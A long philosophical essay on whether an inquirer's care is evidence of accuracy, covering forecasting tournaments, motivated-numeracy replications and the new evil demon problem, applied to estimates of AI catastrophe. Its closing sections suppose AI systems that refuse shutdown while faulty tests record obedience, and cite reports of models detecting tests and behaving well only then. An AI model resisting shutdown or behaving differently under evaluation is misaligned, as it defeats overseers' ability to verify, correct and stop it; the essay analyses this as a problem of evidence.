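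*Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check* discusses a duty to recheck one's reasoning after learning from a trustworthy source that it may be faulty. If Ana learns that someone as careful as Ben has reached a figure 30 times hers, she has some reason to recheck her own. Ben has the same kind of reason when he learns of Ana's figure, since her record shows that she is often right about politics.

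### William Miller and the careful crank

A person can gather evidence for years, reason openly and still be badly wrong. In 1816 William Miller, a farmer in New York State, began studying the Bible verse by verse with a concordance, an index that shows where each word occurs. He read in the Book of Daniel that the sanctuary would be cleansed after 2,300 days. He took each day to stand for a year and the cleansing to mean the return of Christ. He started counting in 457 BC, the date he accepted for a Persian decree about restoring Jerusalem. Since 2,300 − 457 = 1,843, he concluded that Christ would return in about 1843.

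By his own account, Miller spent several more years raising objections to his own conclusion before announcing it, and he later said that his critics had never produced one he hadn't already considered. He began to lecture in 1831 and published his calculations, so anyone could check them. By the early 1840s tens of thousands of people expected the Second Advent. When his deadline passed in the spring of 1844, he admitted his mistake. Some of his followers then settled on 22 October 1844, partly because there was no year 0, so the count ended a year later than subtraction suggests. Miller accepted the new date shortly before it arrived. After that date also passed, he continued to believe that Christ would come soon, until his death in 1849.

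Miller would do well on much of the table above. He looked for objections, published his reasons and confessed his error even though doing so harmed him considerably. As Montmarquet's example of Ptolemy makes clear, being wrong doesn't by itself show a defect of character. Responsibilists could accept that Miller was a virtuous inquirer, but then a reader would learn little about whether to believe Ben from hearing that he is one too.

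A critic could also say that Miller lacked sobriety. He looks like one of Montmarquet's enthusiasts, who accept what their own evidence doesn't support. But to show this, the critic has to decide whether the Book of Daniel supports any date for the end of the world, which can't be determined from Miller's work habits. Some biblical scholars of his time argued that Daniel's days were ordinary days and that the passage concerned the desecration of the Temple in the second century BC. They could assess his argument this way without knowing anything about his character.

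If another farmer had used the same method with equal care and concluded that the world was safe until 2240, he would have been no better an inquirer than Miller, though he would never have had to admit a mistake.

Miller's case does show how to improve one of the checks. He corrected the date but never gave up the assumption that a day stood for a year, which every date depended on. A critic should therefore ask Ben in advance what would make him abandon his method of estimating the risk, not only what would move his estimate from 15% to 12%. The critic should ask the same question of someone who thinks catastrophe is almost impossible.

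### Whether good character is part of knowing

Miller's patience led him to collect a great deal of material, but it didn't make him a good judge of what the material showed. Philosophers disagree about whether character contributes only to collecting evidence or also to judging it. Ernest Sosa gives responsibility a place in his theory of knowledge, but he doesn't treat traits such as open-mindedness and intellectual courage as central to it. Baehr (2016), in *Responsibilist Virtues and the 'Charmed Inner Circle' of Traditional Epistemology*, identifies three reasons for Sosa's view: these traits require too much of a person's motives, they are partly ethical, and they put a person in a position to know something without being part of the knowledge itself. Baehr argues that none of these is a good reason to exclude them.

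Fleisher largely sides with Sosa on the last point. He describes a woman who is good at working out where her cat might be and at recognising a cat when she sees one. She searches for her cat and finds it on the computer. He calls her ability to recognise cats constitutive, because using it is part of what it is for her to know that the cat is there. He calls her ability to search auxiliary, because it only gets her to the right room. On his view, character traits such as open-mindedness involve families of auxiliary abilities, and the traits have epistemic value because of the constitutive abilities they assist.

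Baehr's examples include a reporter who learns the truth through courage and a historian who honestly admits a mistake. The reporter fits Fleisher's account, since courage may get her to a witness but won't help her judge whether the witness is lying. The historian is harder to classify, because his honesty seems to operate when he decides what to believe. Without it, he might have explained away the document that refuted him. He also needed skill with documents, and Fleisher could reply that honesty merely allowed him to use it.

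Baehr also argues that the reliability of character traits should be tested differently from that of eyesight. People need courage and persistence mainly when conditions are bad, so even those who have these virtues will reach the truth less often than someone looking at a tree in daylight. Fleisher makes a similar allowance for creative abilities. A scientist can be good at inventing hypotheses even if far fewer than half turn out to be true. By this standard, Ben could be very good at thinking of ways AI might cause a catastrophe, though most will never happen. This talent would not be evidence that he is good at estimating how likely they are.

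On Fleisher's account, calling someone "open-minded" is also too vague as praise. He finds at least three abilities in Baehr's examples of open-mindedness: stepping outside one's own beliefs, thinking in unconventional ways, and judging fairly between two opposing positions. A person could easily have some of these without the others. Someone with many unconventional ideas might still judge unfairly between people who expect a catastrophe and people who don't.

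Other people can benefit from Ben's care even if he weighs evidence badly. In another of Fleisher's examples, a physicist thinks of a hypothesis, tests it and judges that the results support it. A referee who reads her paper can come to know the same thing by assessing the same evidence, though he discovered none of it. If Ben has recorded his sources and stated each side's arguments fairly, Ana could spend a month with his notes and form a new estimate without giving any weight to his 15%.

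## Whether careful inquirers are more accurate

Most people who hear Ben's 15% figure won't spend a month studying his notes, so they will want to know whether his care is itself a reason to trust it. If careful people tend to be more accurate, evidence that Ben inquired responsibly is also indirect evidence that he is reliable. Psychologists can test this link on questions whose answers they know or will soon learn.

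### Habits and accuracy in a forecasting tournament

In 2011, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began a forecasting tournament between university teams. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) covers 743 forecasters on the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, over its first two years. Forecasters chose from 199 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by 1 April 2012. They answered 121 on average and could revise each forecast until the question closed.

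The researchers measured accuracy by Brier score, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions each person chose. The 100 best forecasters on the first 25 questions stayed well ahead of the 100 worst for the rest of the two years, which luck alone wouldn't explain.

The table shows how strongly several characteristics went with accuracy. A positive number means that people with more of the characteristic were more accurate.

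| Characteristic | How the researchers measured it | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Open-mindedness | Agreement with seven statements about good thinking | 0.10 |
| Training in probability | Random assignment | 0.17 |
| Intelligence | Reasoning and number tests | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | True-or-false tests | 0.22 |
| Working in a team | Random assignment | 0.30 |
| Deliberation | Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
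| Updating | Number of forecasts per question | 0.49 |

Open-mindedness comes closest to the virtues that responsibilists describe, but it has the weakest correlation with accuracy. The correlation is 0.10, which accounts for about 1% of the variation. The true link may be somewhat stronger, because nearly all these forecasters rated themselves as open-minded, so their scores varied little. The questionnaire was also imprecise, but the standard correction for imprecision in both measures raises the correlation only to about 0.13.

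People's behavior predicted their accuracy better than their descriptions of themselves did. Frequent updating had the strongest link to accuracy, but that link disappeared when Mellers and colleagues looked only at each person's first forecast on a question. One question, released in November 2011, was whether Bashar al-Assad would still be President of Syria at the end of January 2012. Someone who revised her forecast in late January had two more months of news and only a few days left to predict. Frequent updaters did better largely because their later forecasts used later information. Ben has revised his estimate for five years, but the question of whether a catastrophe will happen by 2100 is hardly any closer to being settled, so the strongest finding in the table gives him little support.

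The link between deliberation and accuracy is more relevant to Ben, though teamwork explains some of it, since team members both deliberated longer and forecast better. A smaller link remained after the researchers controlled for teamwork and the other characteristics. They also point out that knowledgeable and intelligent people may have put in more effort because they enjoyed the task.

The clearest evidence that careful methods improve accuracy comes from training that researchers assigned at random. Trainees learned to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates and watch for wishful thinking, all of which a conscientious inquirer would want to do anyway, and they became somewhat more accurate.

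### How open-mindedness helps

An open-minded person might do better because she collects more information or because she judges it more fairly. Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013) ran three online studies that help to separate these explanations, reported in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*. They used a questionnaire to measure "actively open-minded thinking", which includes considering evidence that goes against a favoured belief and giving a problem enough time.

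In the first study, 183 people saw a jumble of objects for four seconds and judged which kind was the most common. They could look again as often as they liked. Open-minded people looked more often and gave more accurate answers. In the second study, 220 people did the same tasks, but the researchers fixed the number of looks at two, five or eight. Open-mindedness no longer predicted accuracy, so it had apparently helped in the first study by making people look more, not by making them better judges of what they saw.

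That fits Fleisher's view that open-mindedness assists other abilities. But the participants in the second study had no earlier opinion about the objects, so they had little chance to show fairness towards unwelcome evidence. Someone who has believed for years that AI is dangerous, or that it is safe, needs that fairness much more.

In the third study, 200 people predicted the winners of ten past American football games. Before each prediction, they could request up to ten facts about the teams. People who requested more facts predicted better in the six games that the team with the better record won (correlation 0.31), but worse in the four upsets (correlation −0.50). Open-minded people again collected more information, which misled them in the upsets.

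Backing the team with the better record is sensible, and nobody can tell which games will be exceptions until they are played, so the upsets don't show that the careful participants reasoned badly. The study shows that care brings people closer to what the available evidence supports. If the available evidence about AI catastrophe is misleading, a careful person may end up further from the truth than a careless one, whether the evidence points to 0.5% or 15%.

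### Skill in the service of a commitment

Ben also has technical skill, and he might use it to defend an opinion he already holds. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, reported an experiment that seemed to show skilled people doing this. They tested 1,111 American adults on numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason carefully with numbers. Then they gave each person a small table of invented results. One version concerned a skin cream:

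| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The cream made recovery less likely. Only 75% of the people who used it got better, compared with 84% of those who did not use it. At a glance it seems to work, because 223 is by far the largest number.

Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, with crime in place of the rash. The researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the correct answer sometimes favoured the cream or the ban and sometimes counted against it. With the skin cream, more numerate people did better whichever answer was correct. With the handgun ban, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. As a result, the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed with each other the most.

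Kahan (2017), the published version of the study, explains how this could happen. The quick reading of the table is wrong, and working out the percentages takes effort. A numerate person who likes the quick answer accepts it. If she dislikes it, she looks harder and finds the mistake, which a less numerate person may be unable to do. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) argues that this isn't motivated reasoning, because people's motives affect whether they calculate, but they calculate honestly when they do. Ben could make the same mistake by checking only the arguments whose conclusions he dislikes. Each check would look conscientious, so a critic would also have to find out which arguments he hadn't checked.

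Later studies have mostly failed to confirm that skill makes people more partisan. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent study that confirmed the effect, six that failed to, and three with mixed results. The mixed results include *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). The failures include *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, in which 1,114 Democrats and Republicans interpreted data on subjects such as masks and vaccines about equally well.

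Such counts depend on what a replication has to show. In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) gave 746 people, mostly British, a version about immigration policy. They say they reproduced the effect, but they didn't find more polarisation among highly numerate people. Stagnaro and colleagues call this a failure, which seems right if the question is whether skill makes bias worse. But Connor and colleagues also describe as successes two American projects, by Washburn and Skitka and by Khanna and Sood, that don't appear in the later list. A 2017 guest post for Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, also questioned whether one of the earliest failures was a convincing replication.

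Kahan and Ellen Peters had suggested that some attempts failed because their samples were small and unrepresentative. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, after confirming with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable. They tested people on gun control and four other divisive subjects. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. This advantage was nearly identical at every level of numeracy, and more numerate people did better whether or not the answer suited their politics.

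In *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, Yu and Opfer (2024) studied 1,000 American adults and found the effect when they classified people by their earlier opinions about gun control, but not when they classified them by political identity. Stagnaro and colleagues had found no such pattern for earlier beliefs, and their result deserves more weight because their sample was larger and more representative, and because Yu and Opfer registered their plan only after analysing 429 participants. According to a November 2025 study of 504 people in Britain, in the NOMIS Foundation's *Publications in Cognitive control by NOMIS researchers*, it is still contested whether reflection increases politically motivated reasoning or helps people overcome it.

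The evidence so far gives little reason to think that Ben's skill makes him more biased, or that it protects him from bias, since the most numerate people in the largest of these studies still did better when they liked the answer. Numeracy is different from conscientiousness. A conscientious person checks the results she welcomes as well as those she doesn't, and none of these experiments measured whether people had that habit.

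### From scored questions to unscored ones

The case for treating Ben's care as evidence of his accuracy has three premises:

1. On questions with known outcomes, careful inquirers are more accurate than careless ones.
2. Ben was careful in the ways that went with accuracy on those questions.
3. Whatever makes care pay on those questions also makes it pay on the question of AI catastrophe.

If all three premises are true, Ben's estimate is likely to be more accurate than that of an otherwise similar person who took less care. The studies support the first premise, though the links they found are modest. The second premise needs checking. The tournament measured how long people spent on questions about next month's politics, and five years of reading may be a different kind of effort.

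The third premise is the most doubtful. Suppose that care helps mainly because people learn from their scores. A forecaster who spends an hour on each question and then sees how she did can find out which sources helped and which wasted her time. After a hundred questions, an hour of work improves her forecasts much more than it did at the start. Without scores, she might keep using the wrong sources for years. If care does help mainly through scores, the first two premises could be true of Ben, but the third would be false, because nobody has ever scored an estimate of AI catastrophe.

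The tournament's organisers recalculated forecasters' scores whenever a question closed and published rankings of the leaders. Mellers and colleagues think this feedback helps to explain why some forecasters did so well. They also found that the correlation between accuracy and one intelligence test fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50, as one might expect if practice helped people with lower test scores catch up. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers 2015) concludes that superforecasters are partly discovered and partly created. If practice with feedback helped create them, their success is weaker evidence that someone with the same habits but no such practice would be accurate.

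Every forecaster in the tournament received scores, so the results can't show whether deliberation would have helped without scores. Organisers could test this by withholding scores from a random half of the forecasters and comparing how well care predicted accuracy in each half. If care predicted accuracy equally well in both halves, the third premise would be more plausible.

The first study by Haran and colleagues offers some support for the premise that careful inquirers are more accurate. People who looked more often did better at counting objects, although the study reports no feedback between screens. But people already know from ordinary life that a second look helps with counting. Ben has no comparable experience to show that reading another hundred papers will improve his estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe. The premise is safer to rely on when he can discover his mistakes, as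 when he checks a calculation, than when he turns his reading into a probability.

### What a modest link says about one person

Even if all three premises hold, a correlation describes a group, and we may learn little about Ben from it. Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation between care and accuracy is 0.3 and that both follow a bell curve. Ben's care is one standard deviation above average, so he is more careful than about 84% of people. Ana, who spent an afternoon reading, is one standard deviation below average in care.

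The best guess about Ben's accuracy is then 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 standard deviations above average, which would make him more accurate than about 62% of people. For Ana, the best guess is 0.3 below. But people who are equally careful still differ greatly in accuracy. The standard deviation among them is

√(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.95

which is only 5% less than among people in general. The gap of 0.6 between the two best guesses is small beside this variation. The chance that Ben is more accurate than Ana works out at about 67%, so someone who always bet on the more careful person in pairs like this would lose one bet in three.

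This calculation ignores Ana's political record, which might reduce or reverse Ben's advantage. It also assumes that the link holds without feedback. If a reader thinks there is an even chance that the link disappears completely, the 67% falls to about 59%, the average of 67% and 50%. All these figures stay the same if Ben says 0.5% and Ana says 15%.

The same correlation would be very useful to someone choosing a large group. If one group had 100 people as careful as Ben and another had 100 as careful as Ana, the first group's members would almost certainly be more accurate on average, provided that their errors were independent. A reader who has only Ben's estimate can't average out his individual strengths and weaknesses.

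## Whether justification depends on the facts: the new evil demon problem

Even the most careful inquirer could be wrong about almost everything if her evidence were misleading enough. Philosophers have disagreed for forty years about whether her beliefs would be justified. Anyone who judges Ana or Ben after the event faces a milder version of this question, because either of them may have reasoned well from misleading evidence.

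### Norma and Vicki

René Descartes imagined a demon who deceives someone about the entire external world, and asked how anyone could know that they weren't its victim. In 1983, Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen used the demon to ask what reliabilists should say about the victim's beliefs, and Cohen developed their argument in 1984. They weren't trying to show that people know nothing, nor were they asking what makes a character trait admirable, as Montmarquet did with his demon.

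Graham, in *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, tells the story with two women. Norma is walking around a park, and her senses reliably inform her about it. Vicki has exactly the same experiences, but she is floating in a vat of nutrients while a supercomputer stimulates her senses. When both of them seem to see a pond, Norma believes correctly that there is a pond in front of her, and Vicki believes it falsely. Vicki has no way of detecting the deception. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* sets out the argument in three steps, which for these two women become:

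1. Vicki's beliefs are no less justified than Norma's.
2. The processes that produce Vicki's beliefs are wholly unreliable.
3. So a belief can be justified even if the process that produced it is unreliable.

The conclusion contradicts process reliabilism. It also depends on the assumption that Norma's beliefs are justified, since, as Littlejohn points out in *A Plea for Epistemic Excuses*, two beliefs can be equally justified when neither is justified. Few people doubt that assumption, and Vicki's processes are unreliable by stipulation, so the dispute is about whether Vicki is as justified as Norma. Cohen argued that if a demon were deceiving all of us now, we would still have all our actual reasons for our beliefs. He thought a fact nobody had noticed shouldn't change whether those beliefs are justified.

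Some philosophers draw a more general conclusion, called mentalism, which Egeland (2018) defends in *The demon that makes us go mental*. Mentalists hold that what a person has justification to believe depends entirely on her non-factive mental states, which are states she could be in whether or not their content is true. Seeming to see a pond is such a state, but seeing that there is a pond is not, because it requires that there be a pond. Norma and Vicki share all their non-factive states, so if mentalism is true, they have justification to believe the same things, and reliability makes no difference to justification.

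Most philosophers who have written about the case share Cohen's intuition. Experiments by John Turri suggest that people without philosophical training lean the other way. Egeland concedes this but replies that expert intuitions deserve more authority. That is debatable, because philosophers may have picked up the intuition along with the theories it supports.

### Denying that Vicki is justified

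A reliabilist can say that Vicki's beliefs are unjustified. Sosa called this response "heroic", and Jack Lyons and Thomas Senor have defended it. They think of justification as a good route to the truth, and Vicki's beliefs about her surroundings have no chance of being true. They usually grant that she is rational, though.

The main objection to calling Vicki's beliefs unjustified is that it seems to find fault with someone who has done nothing wrong. Vicki reasoned exactly as Norma did, so a critic can't point to a step where she made a mistake. A reliabilist could answer, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, that people sometimes do what they shouldn't because they are blamelessly ignorant of a relevant fact. Vicki's beliefs could therefore be unjustified without her deserving any blame.

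Kent Bach and Mylan Engel soften the denial by separating the believer from the belief. On their view, Vicki takes as much care as Norma and so is as justified in believing what she does, but her beliefs are not justified. Jonathan Kvanvig and Christopher Menzel object that if a person is justified in believing something, her belief must be justified too. They may be right about how philosophers should use the word "justified", but the distinction would still be useful to someone who admired how Ben worked and doubted his 15%.

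### Reliability in some other place

Most reliabilists have preferred to agree that Vicki is justified. They look for circumstances in which her way of forming beliefs is reliable, and argue that her justification depends on its success there.

Goldman proposed in 1986 that to justify beliefs, a process has to be reliable in normal worlds, which are possible worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. Trusting one's senses is reliable in such worlds, so Vicki's beliefs pass. In Cohen's counterexample, aliens live among "clairvoyance waves" and use them to detect their surroundings as accurately as we do with light and sound. Their beliefs seem justified, although clairvoyance is unreliable in normal worlds. The proposal also makes reliability depend too much on popular opinion. If one of our general beliefs were that no technology ever destroys its makers, a method that assumed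 this would count as reliable however dangerous AI really was. Goldman abandoned the proposal two years later.

He replaced it with a distinction between strong and weak justification. A strongly justified belief comes from a process that is reliable in the circumstances where the person forms it. A weakly justified belief comes from an unreliable process, but the person is blameless for holding it. Norma's beliefs are strongly justified and Vicki's are weakly justified. BonJour complained that this gives Vicki a lesser kind of justification, when the intuition was that she is *as* justified as Norma.

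Goldman could have answered this complaint by counting every blameless belief as weakly justified. Both women would then have weak justification, and Norma would have strong justification too. But a man brainwashed into a belief may also be blameless, and Robert Audi stresses that Vicki's beliefs have more in their favour than his. She responds sensibly to what she seems to see, while he doesn't respond to anything.

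Sosa and Comesaña offered another pair of terms. A belief is apt-justified if it comes from an ability that is reliable in the world where the person uses it, and adroit-justified if the ability is reliable in our actual world. Sosa later gave "apt" and "adroit" the different meanings that fit his archer. Vicki's beliefs are adroit-justified because eyesight works well here. Goldman doubted that ordinary people judge beliefs by two such standards. Graham objects that Sosa's account has a strange consequence. For Sosa, "our actual world" refers to whichever world the speaker is in, so we speak truly when we say that Vicki's beliefs are justified, but Vicki speaks falsely if she says the same about herself.

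Brad Majors and Sarah Sawyer require reliability in a person's home world, meaning the environments that gave her thoughts their content, so the verdict doesn't depend on the speaker. If one of two physically identical people grows up around gold and the other around a metal that only looks like gold, each thinks about the metal she grew up around. So if Vicki had spent her whole life in the vat, she might have no thoughts about ponds, and then she wouldn't be Norma's mental duplicate.

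Comesaña points out that the demon could start deceiving Vicki after she has lived normally for thirty years. She would then have the same thoughts as Norma, and her new beliefs would seem just as justified. Majors and Sawyer can agree, since her senses were reliable in her home environment. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, she would then be correct if she believed that her new beliefs were justified, but mistaken if she inferred that they came from reliable processes, which is awkward for a theory that explains justification by reliability.

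Tyler Burge has a similar theory about perception, and Graham thinks it gives better verdicts than Goldman's or Sosa's. But he still asks why success in a person's home environment should justify their beliefs once they have left it. He compares this to Scottish banknotes, which aren't worth anything in a New Jersey café just because they would buy coffee in Glasgow.

Baysan (2017), in *A New Response to the New Evil Demon Problem*, argues that reliabilists don't need to assess reliability in another place, because reliability is a disposition and a thing can have a disposition that it never shows. If a sorcerer casts a spell to protect a fragile vase whenever something strikes it, the vase never breaks, but it is still fragile. In the same way, Vicki's perception is still disposed to produce true beliefs, even though the demon prevents it from doing so.

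Madison (2021) replies in *Reliabilists Should Still Fear the Demon* with a more powerful demon, who deceives Vicki in every world where she could exist. Her senses then couldn't produce true beliefs in any world, so it is hard to see what disposition toward truth they still have, yet she seems as justified as before. Baysan could perhaps give up this extreme case and keep the ordinary one. Madison also objects, more damagingly, that whether a process leads to the truth depends partly on its surroundings, whereas a vase is fragile because of what it is made of. Baysan says that a reliable process produces mostly true beliefs "in the right circumstances", so he has to specify those circumstances, as Goldman did, and no one yet knows what they are for a method of judging AI catastrophe.

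Madison also asks why anyone should want justified beliefs if they could all be false. The easy answer under simple reliabilism is that justified beliefs are more likely to be true. Reliabilists who call Vicki's beliefs fully justified can't give that answer in her case.

### Excused but not justified

Timothy Williamson and Clayton Littlejohn agree that there is something good about the way Vicki forms beliefs, but they think it excuses her beliefs rather than justifying them. Littlejohn starts from a distinction drawn by the philosopher J. L. Austin. Someone who justifies an action argues that there was good enough reason for it, while someone who offers an excuse admits that there wasn't but argues that he doesn't deserve the blame. Madison's *On Justifications and Excuses* gives the example of a student who breaks a rule by missing a compulsory class but shouldn't be blamed because she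 has a medical certificate.

Williamson applies this to belief through a strict norm that a person should believe something only if she knows it. Vicki breaks this norm whenever she forms a false belief about her surroundings. Williamson derives two weaker norms from the strict one. A person should be disposed to comply with it, and she should do what someone with that disposition would do in her situation. Madison illustrates the idea with an anarchist who paints a fake pedestrian crossing on a road and a law-abiding man who crosses there. The man has crossed illegally, but he did what any law-abiding person would have done. Vicki likewise breaks the strict norm while doing what someone disposed to comply with it would do, and Williamson insists that "excusable failure is not normatively equivalent to success".

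If this is right, Littlejohn argues, Cohen's intuition can't show that Vicki's beliefs are justified, because we would feel just as well disposed towards someone who only had a good excuse. To tell whether her beliefs are justified or merely excused, we would first have to find out which norms govern belief.

Madison accepts the distinction but asks why we should think that Vicki has broken a norm. He proposes to find the norms of belief by asking which beliefs people ought to criticise. Vicki seems to see her hands and has no reason for doubt, so she would deserve criticism if she refused to believe that she had hands, and she deserves none for believing it. A false belief may be bad to have, but having it need not be wrong. Madison's method is reasonable, but it relies on the same reactions that Littlejohn thinks cannot distinguish a justification from an excuse, so neither is likely to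 persuade the other.

Egeland has a more specific objection, based on three victims of deception described by James Pryor:

- One believes whatever he feels like believing.
- Another tries to follow his evidence, but brainwashing or a drug has distorted his reasoning.
- The last follows his evidence correctly.

The drugged man and the man who follows his evidence are both blameless, but only the second seems justified. If Williamson says that both have an excuse because both are disposed to believe well, his account doesn't distinguish them. He describes a similar case in which a device scrambles the brain of Connie, a competent mathematician, and she announces that 179 both is and isn't prime. She has an excuse too, but her belief is much worse than Vicki's.

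Williamson has some room to reply, because he has two weaker norms. The drugged man meets the norm of being disposed to believe well, but only the man who follows his evidence meets the norm of doing what a good believer would do in his situation. This reply may help Williamson's opponents, though. His argument that meeting this last norm merely excuses a belief depends on cases in which a belief meets it and is clearly unjustified. Dykstra, in *What is the tertiary norm of belief?*, argues that the beliefs in those cases don't meet the norm once it is stated more carefully. If so, Williamson needs another reason for saying that Vicki, who does meet it, is only excused.

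A critic can use Pryor's distinction without settling the dispute. If Ben's 15% is badly wrong, he may have multiplied his probabilities incorrectly after a week without sleep, or he may have calculated correctly from sources that misled him. He might have an excuse in both cases, but only in the first would his reasoning have gone wrong.

### Working well in the wrong place

One could also give two separate verdicts on Vicki. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio distinguishes success in believing, such as reaching truth or knowledge, from the dispositions a person shows in forming the belief. She suggests that for nearly any kind of success, good dispositions are neither necessary nor sufficient. A person can even know something while showing bad dispositions. On this approach, Vicki shows good dispositions but fails, and both assessments are correct.

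*The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence* (2025) instead questions the assumption that Norma and Vicki have the same evidence. It argues that evidence often consists of publicly known facts about the world, such as the results scientists rely on, and that a deceived person lacks much of it. But on this view evidence isn't limited to what a person knows, so even a radically deceived person can often have justified beliefs about her surroundings. Norma and Vicki can then both be justified although their evidence differs, contrary to mentalism.

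Graham's own answer relies on biological function. The function of a heart is to pump blood, since hearts exist today partly because earlier hearts pumped blood. He holds that, for a similar reason, perception has the function of reliably producing true beliefs. But a thing can work properly without fulfilling its function. When a car is on a mechanic's lift, its engine can run perfectly even though the car goes nowhere. Similarly, Vicki's perception works properly even though it doesn't reliably produce true beliefs.

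He therefore divides justification, which he also calls warrant, into grades. The lowest grade, which is the only one Vicki has, requires that a belief come from a normally working system whose function is to reach the truth reliably. The second also requires that the person be in normal conditions, the third adds that the belief is true as a result, and the fourth adds that the person wouldn't easily have been wrong. A fifth grade is for beliefs that could never be false.

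Graham's account is meant to solve the problem of the banknotes. He thinks Vicki's perception deserves credit in the vat because "working normally" means working as it did when it succeeded. Unlike a mentalist, he concludes that if perception had never been reliable in its normal conditions, experience wouldn't justify anyone's beliefs, however convincing it felt.

Graham is writing about perception, which has a very long history of success. If we extend his theory to Ben, the result depends on which ability we consider. Ben's abilities to read, calculate and spot bad arguments have succeeded often enough to have a function in Graham's sense. An ability to estimate the probability of unprecedented catastrophes has no past successes to give it one. Ben's estimate may therefore get some justification from the general abilities behind it, but he can't claim that a special sense for catastrophe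 is working as it should. A sceptic can't claim this about his sense that such warnings are exaggerated either.

### The same evidence, but only one catastrophe

Suppose Ben has a duplicate in another world that has been exactly like ours until now. Both men have read the same papers and had the same conversations, and both say 15%. The worlds then diverge by chance. In one, an engineer notices a dangerous fault in an AI system the night before its release. In the other, she is ill that night, and the resulting catastrophe kills many people but leaves survivors.

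Neither man is being deceived by a demon. If 15% matched the real chance given their evidence, a catastrophe would occur in about 15 of every 100 worlds with that history, and their method is equally good in all of them. The same would be true of two duplicates who said 0.5%, if that was the real chance, though a catastrophe would then occur in about one world in 200. Good outcomes don't show that a method is reliable either. As Madison points out, a student who guesses every answer in a quiz correctly has not used a reliable method.

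A bad outcome can still be strong evidence that a method was unreliable. Suppose a reader was 90% sure that Ana's method was good, so that events to which she gives 0.5% happen 0.5% of the time. He gave the other 10% to the possibility that they happen 15% of the time. After a catastrophe, his confidence in her method should fall to

(0.9 × 0.005) / (0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.15) ≈ 23%

If the deadline passes without a catastrophe, it should rise only to about 91%. The catastrophe gives him good reason to trust Ana less, but it doesn't make a good method bad.

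Philosophers who think that a belief is justified only if it is knowledge will judge some people differently even here. *Finding Excuses for J=K* (2022) describes Mary, who sees a fake piece of jewellery in a museum and believes that it is Victorian. A few days later the museum has put the original back, and Mark forms the same belief. On this view his belief is justified and hers isn't. Likewise, a sceptic who flatly declared that AI would never cause a catastrophe would have had an unjustified belief if one occurred. His belief might be unjustified even if no catastrophe occurred, since being right about a favourable bet isn't usually knowledge, as Greco's lottery example showed. Someone who said only that the evidence supported a probability of about 0.5% is more likely to have a justified belief, because a catastrophe wouldn't make that statement false.

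### When all the evidence misleads

The two worlds might differ in a more lasting way than one engineer's illness. Suppose that every laboratory uses the same software to test whether AI systems obey an order to shut down. In one world the software works and the systems obey, while in the other a hidden fault makes the software record refusals as obedience. Researchers in both worlds read identical reports, check them with equal care and conclude that people can always switch these systems off.

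The deception in the faulty world is more limited than the demon's. The researchers there see and remember accurately, but trusting the tests will mislead them about one system after another. They are like Claire, a collector in one of Egeland's examples. She believes that her ring is from the Viking Age because she vividly remembers the sellers as honest, but they were confidence tricksters and the ring is a replica. Egeland thinks her belief is as justified as it would have been if the sellers had been honest.

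Suppose one of the misled researchers becomes a prominent sceptic about AI risk, and a system that refuses to shut down then causes a catastrophe. The main positions judge her as follows:

| Position | Her belief that shutdown was dependable |
|---|---|
| Simple reliabilism | Unjustified, because the tests were unreliable in her world, though she was rational |
| Goldman's two kinds | Weakly justified at most |
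| Reliability in normal or home conditions | Justified, if such tests are reliable in those conditions |
| Williamson and Littlejohn | Unjustified but excused |
| Egeland | As justified as the same belief in the other world |
| Lasonen-Aarnio | A failure that showed good dispositions |
| Graham | The lowest grade of justification at most |

The same verdicts would apply to a warner who raised a false alarm because the fault had recorded obedience as refusal. Philosophers on every side can agree that neither he nor the sceptic deserves blame if they checked as carefully as the subject required. They disagree about whether the false beliefs were justified. If Egeland is right, the sceptic's belief was justified, whereas if Littlejohn is right, the sceptic shouldn't have held it but can't be blamed for doing so.

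None of this settles whether to blame people for acting on such beliefs. Egeland imagines a president who launches a nuclear attack because his advisers have wrongly persuaded him that a hostile country is close to building nuclear weapons. Egeland says the president's belief was justified, but one may think he deserves some blame for the attack. Others will find this too harsh if the evidence was overwhelming, and will blame him only if he should have checked further before doing something irreversible. The same question arises for an official who cancels a safety programme because of false reassurance, or one who closes an industry because of a false alarm.

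After the event, people will also have to decide whether the outcome depended on an accident or on a fault that had corrupted every test. The sceptic's method may have been sound if the outcome depended on an accident, but if the tests were corrupted, no one should rely on her other conclusions from them, however well she reasoned.

### Evidence that changes because someone is collecting it

Drivers slow down when they see a speed camera, so a visible camera makes a road look safer than it is. AI tests can mislead in a similar way if a system recognises them. Researchers have reported that some AI models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently as a result.

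Suppose a safe system passes every test, while an unsafe one misbehaves in 10% of its ordinary uses but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. The value of 100 successful tests then depends on how often the unsafe system would recognise them:

| Tests the unsafe system recognises | Chance that it passes all 100 | How strongly 100 passes favour the safe system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.003% | About 38,000 to 1 |
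| 95% | 61% | About 1.7 to 1 |
| All | 100% | 1 to 1 |

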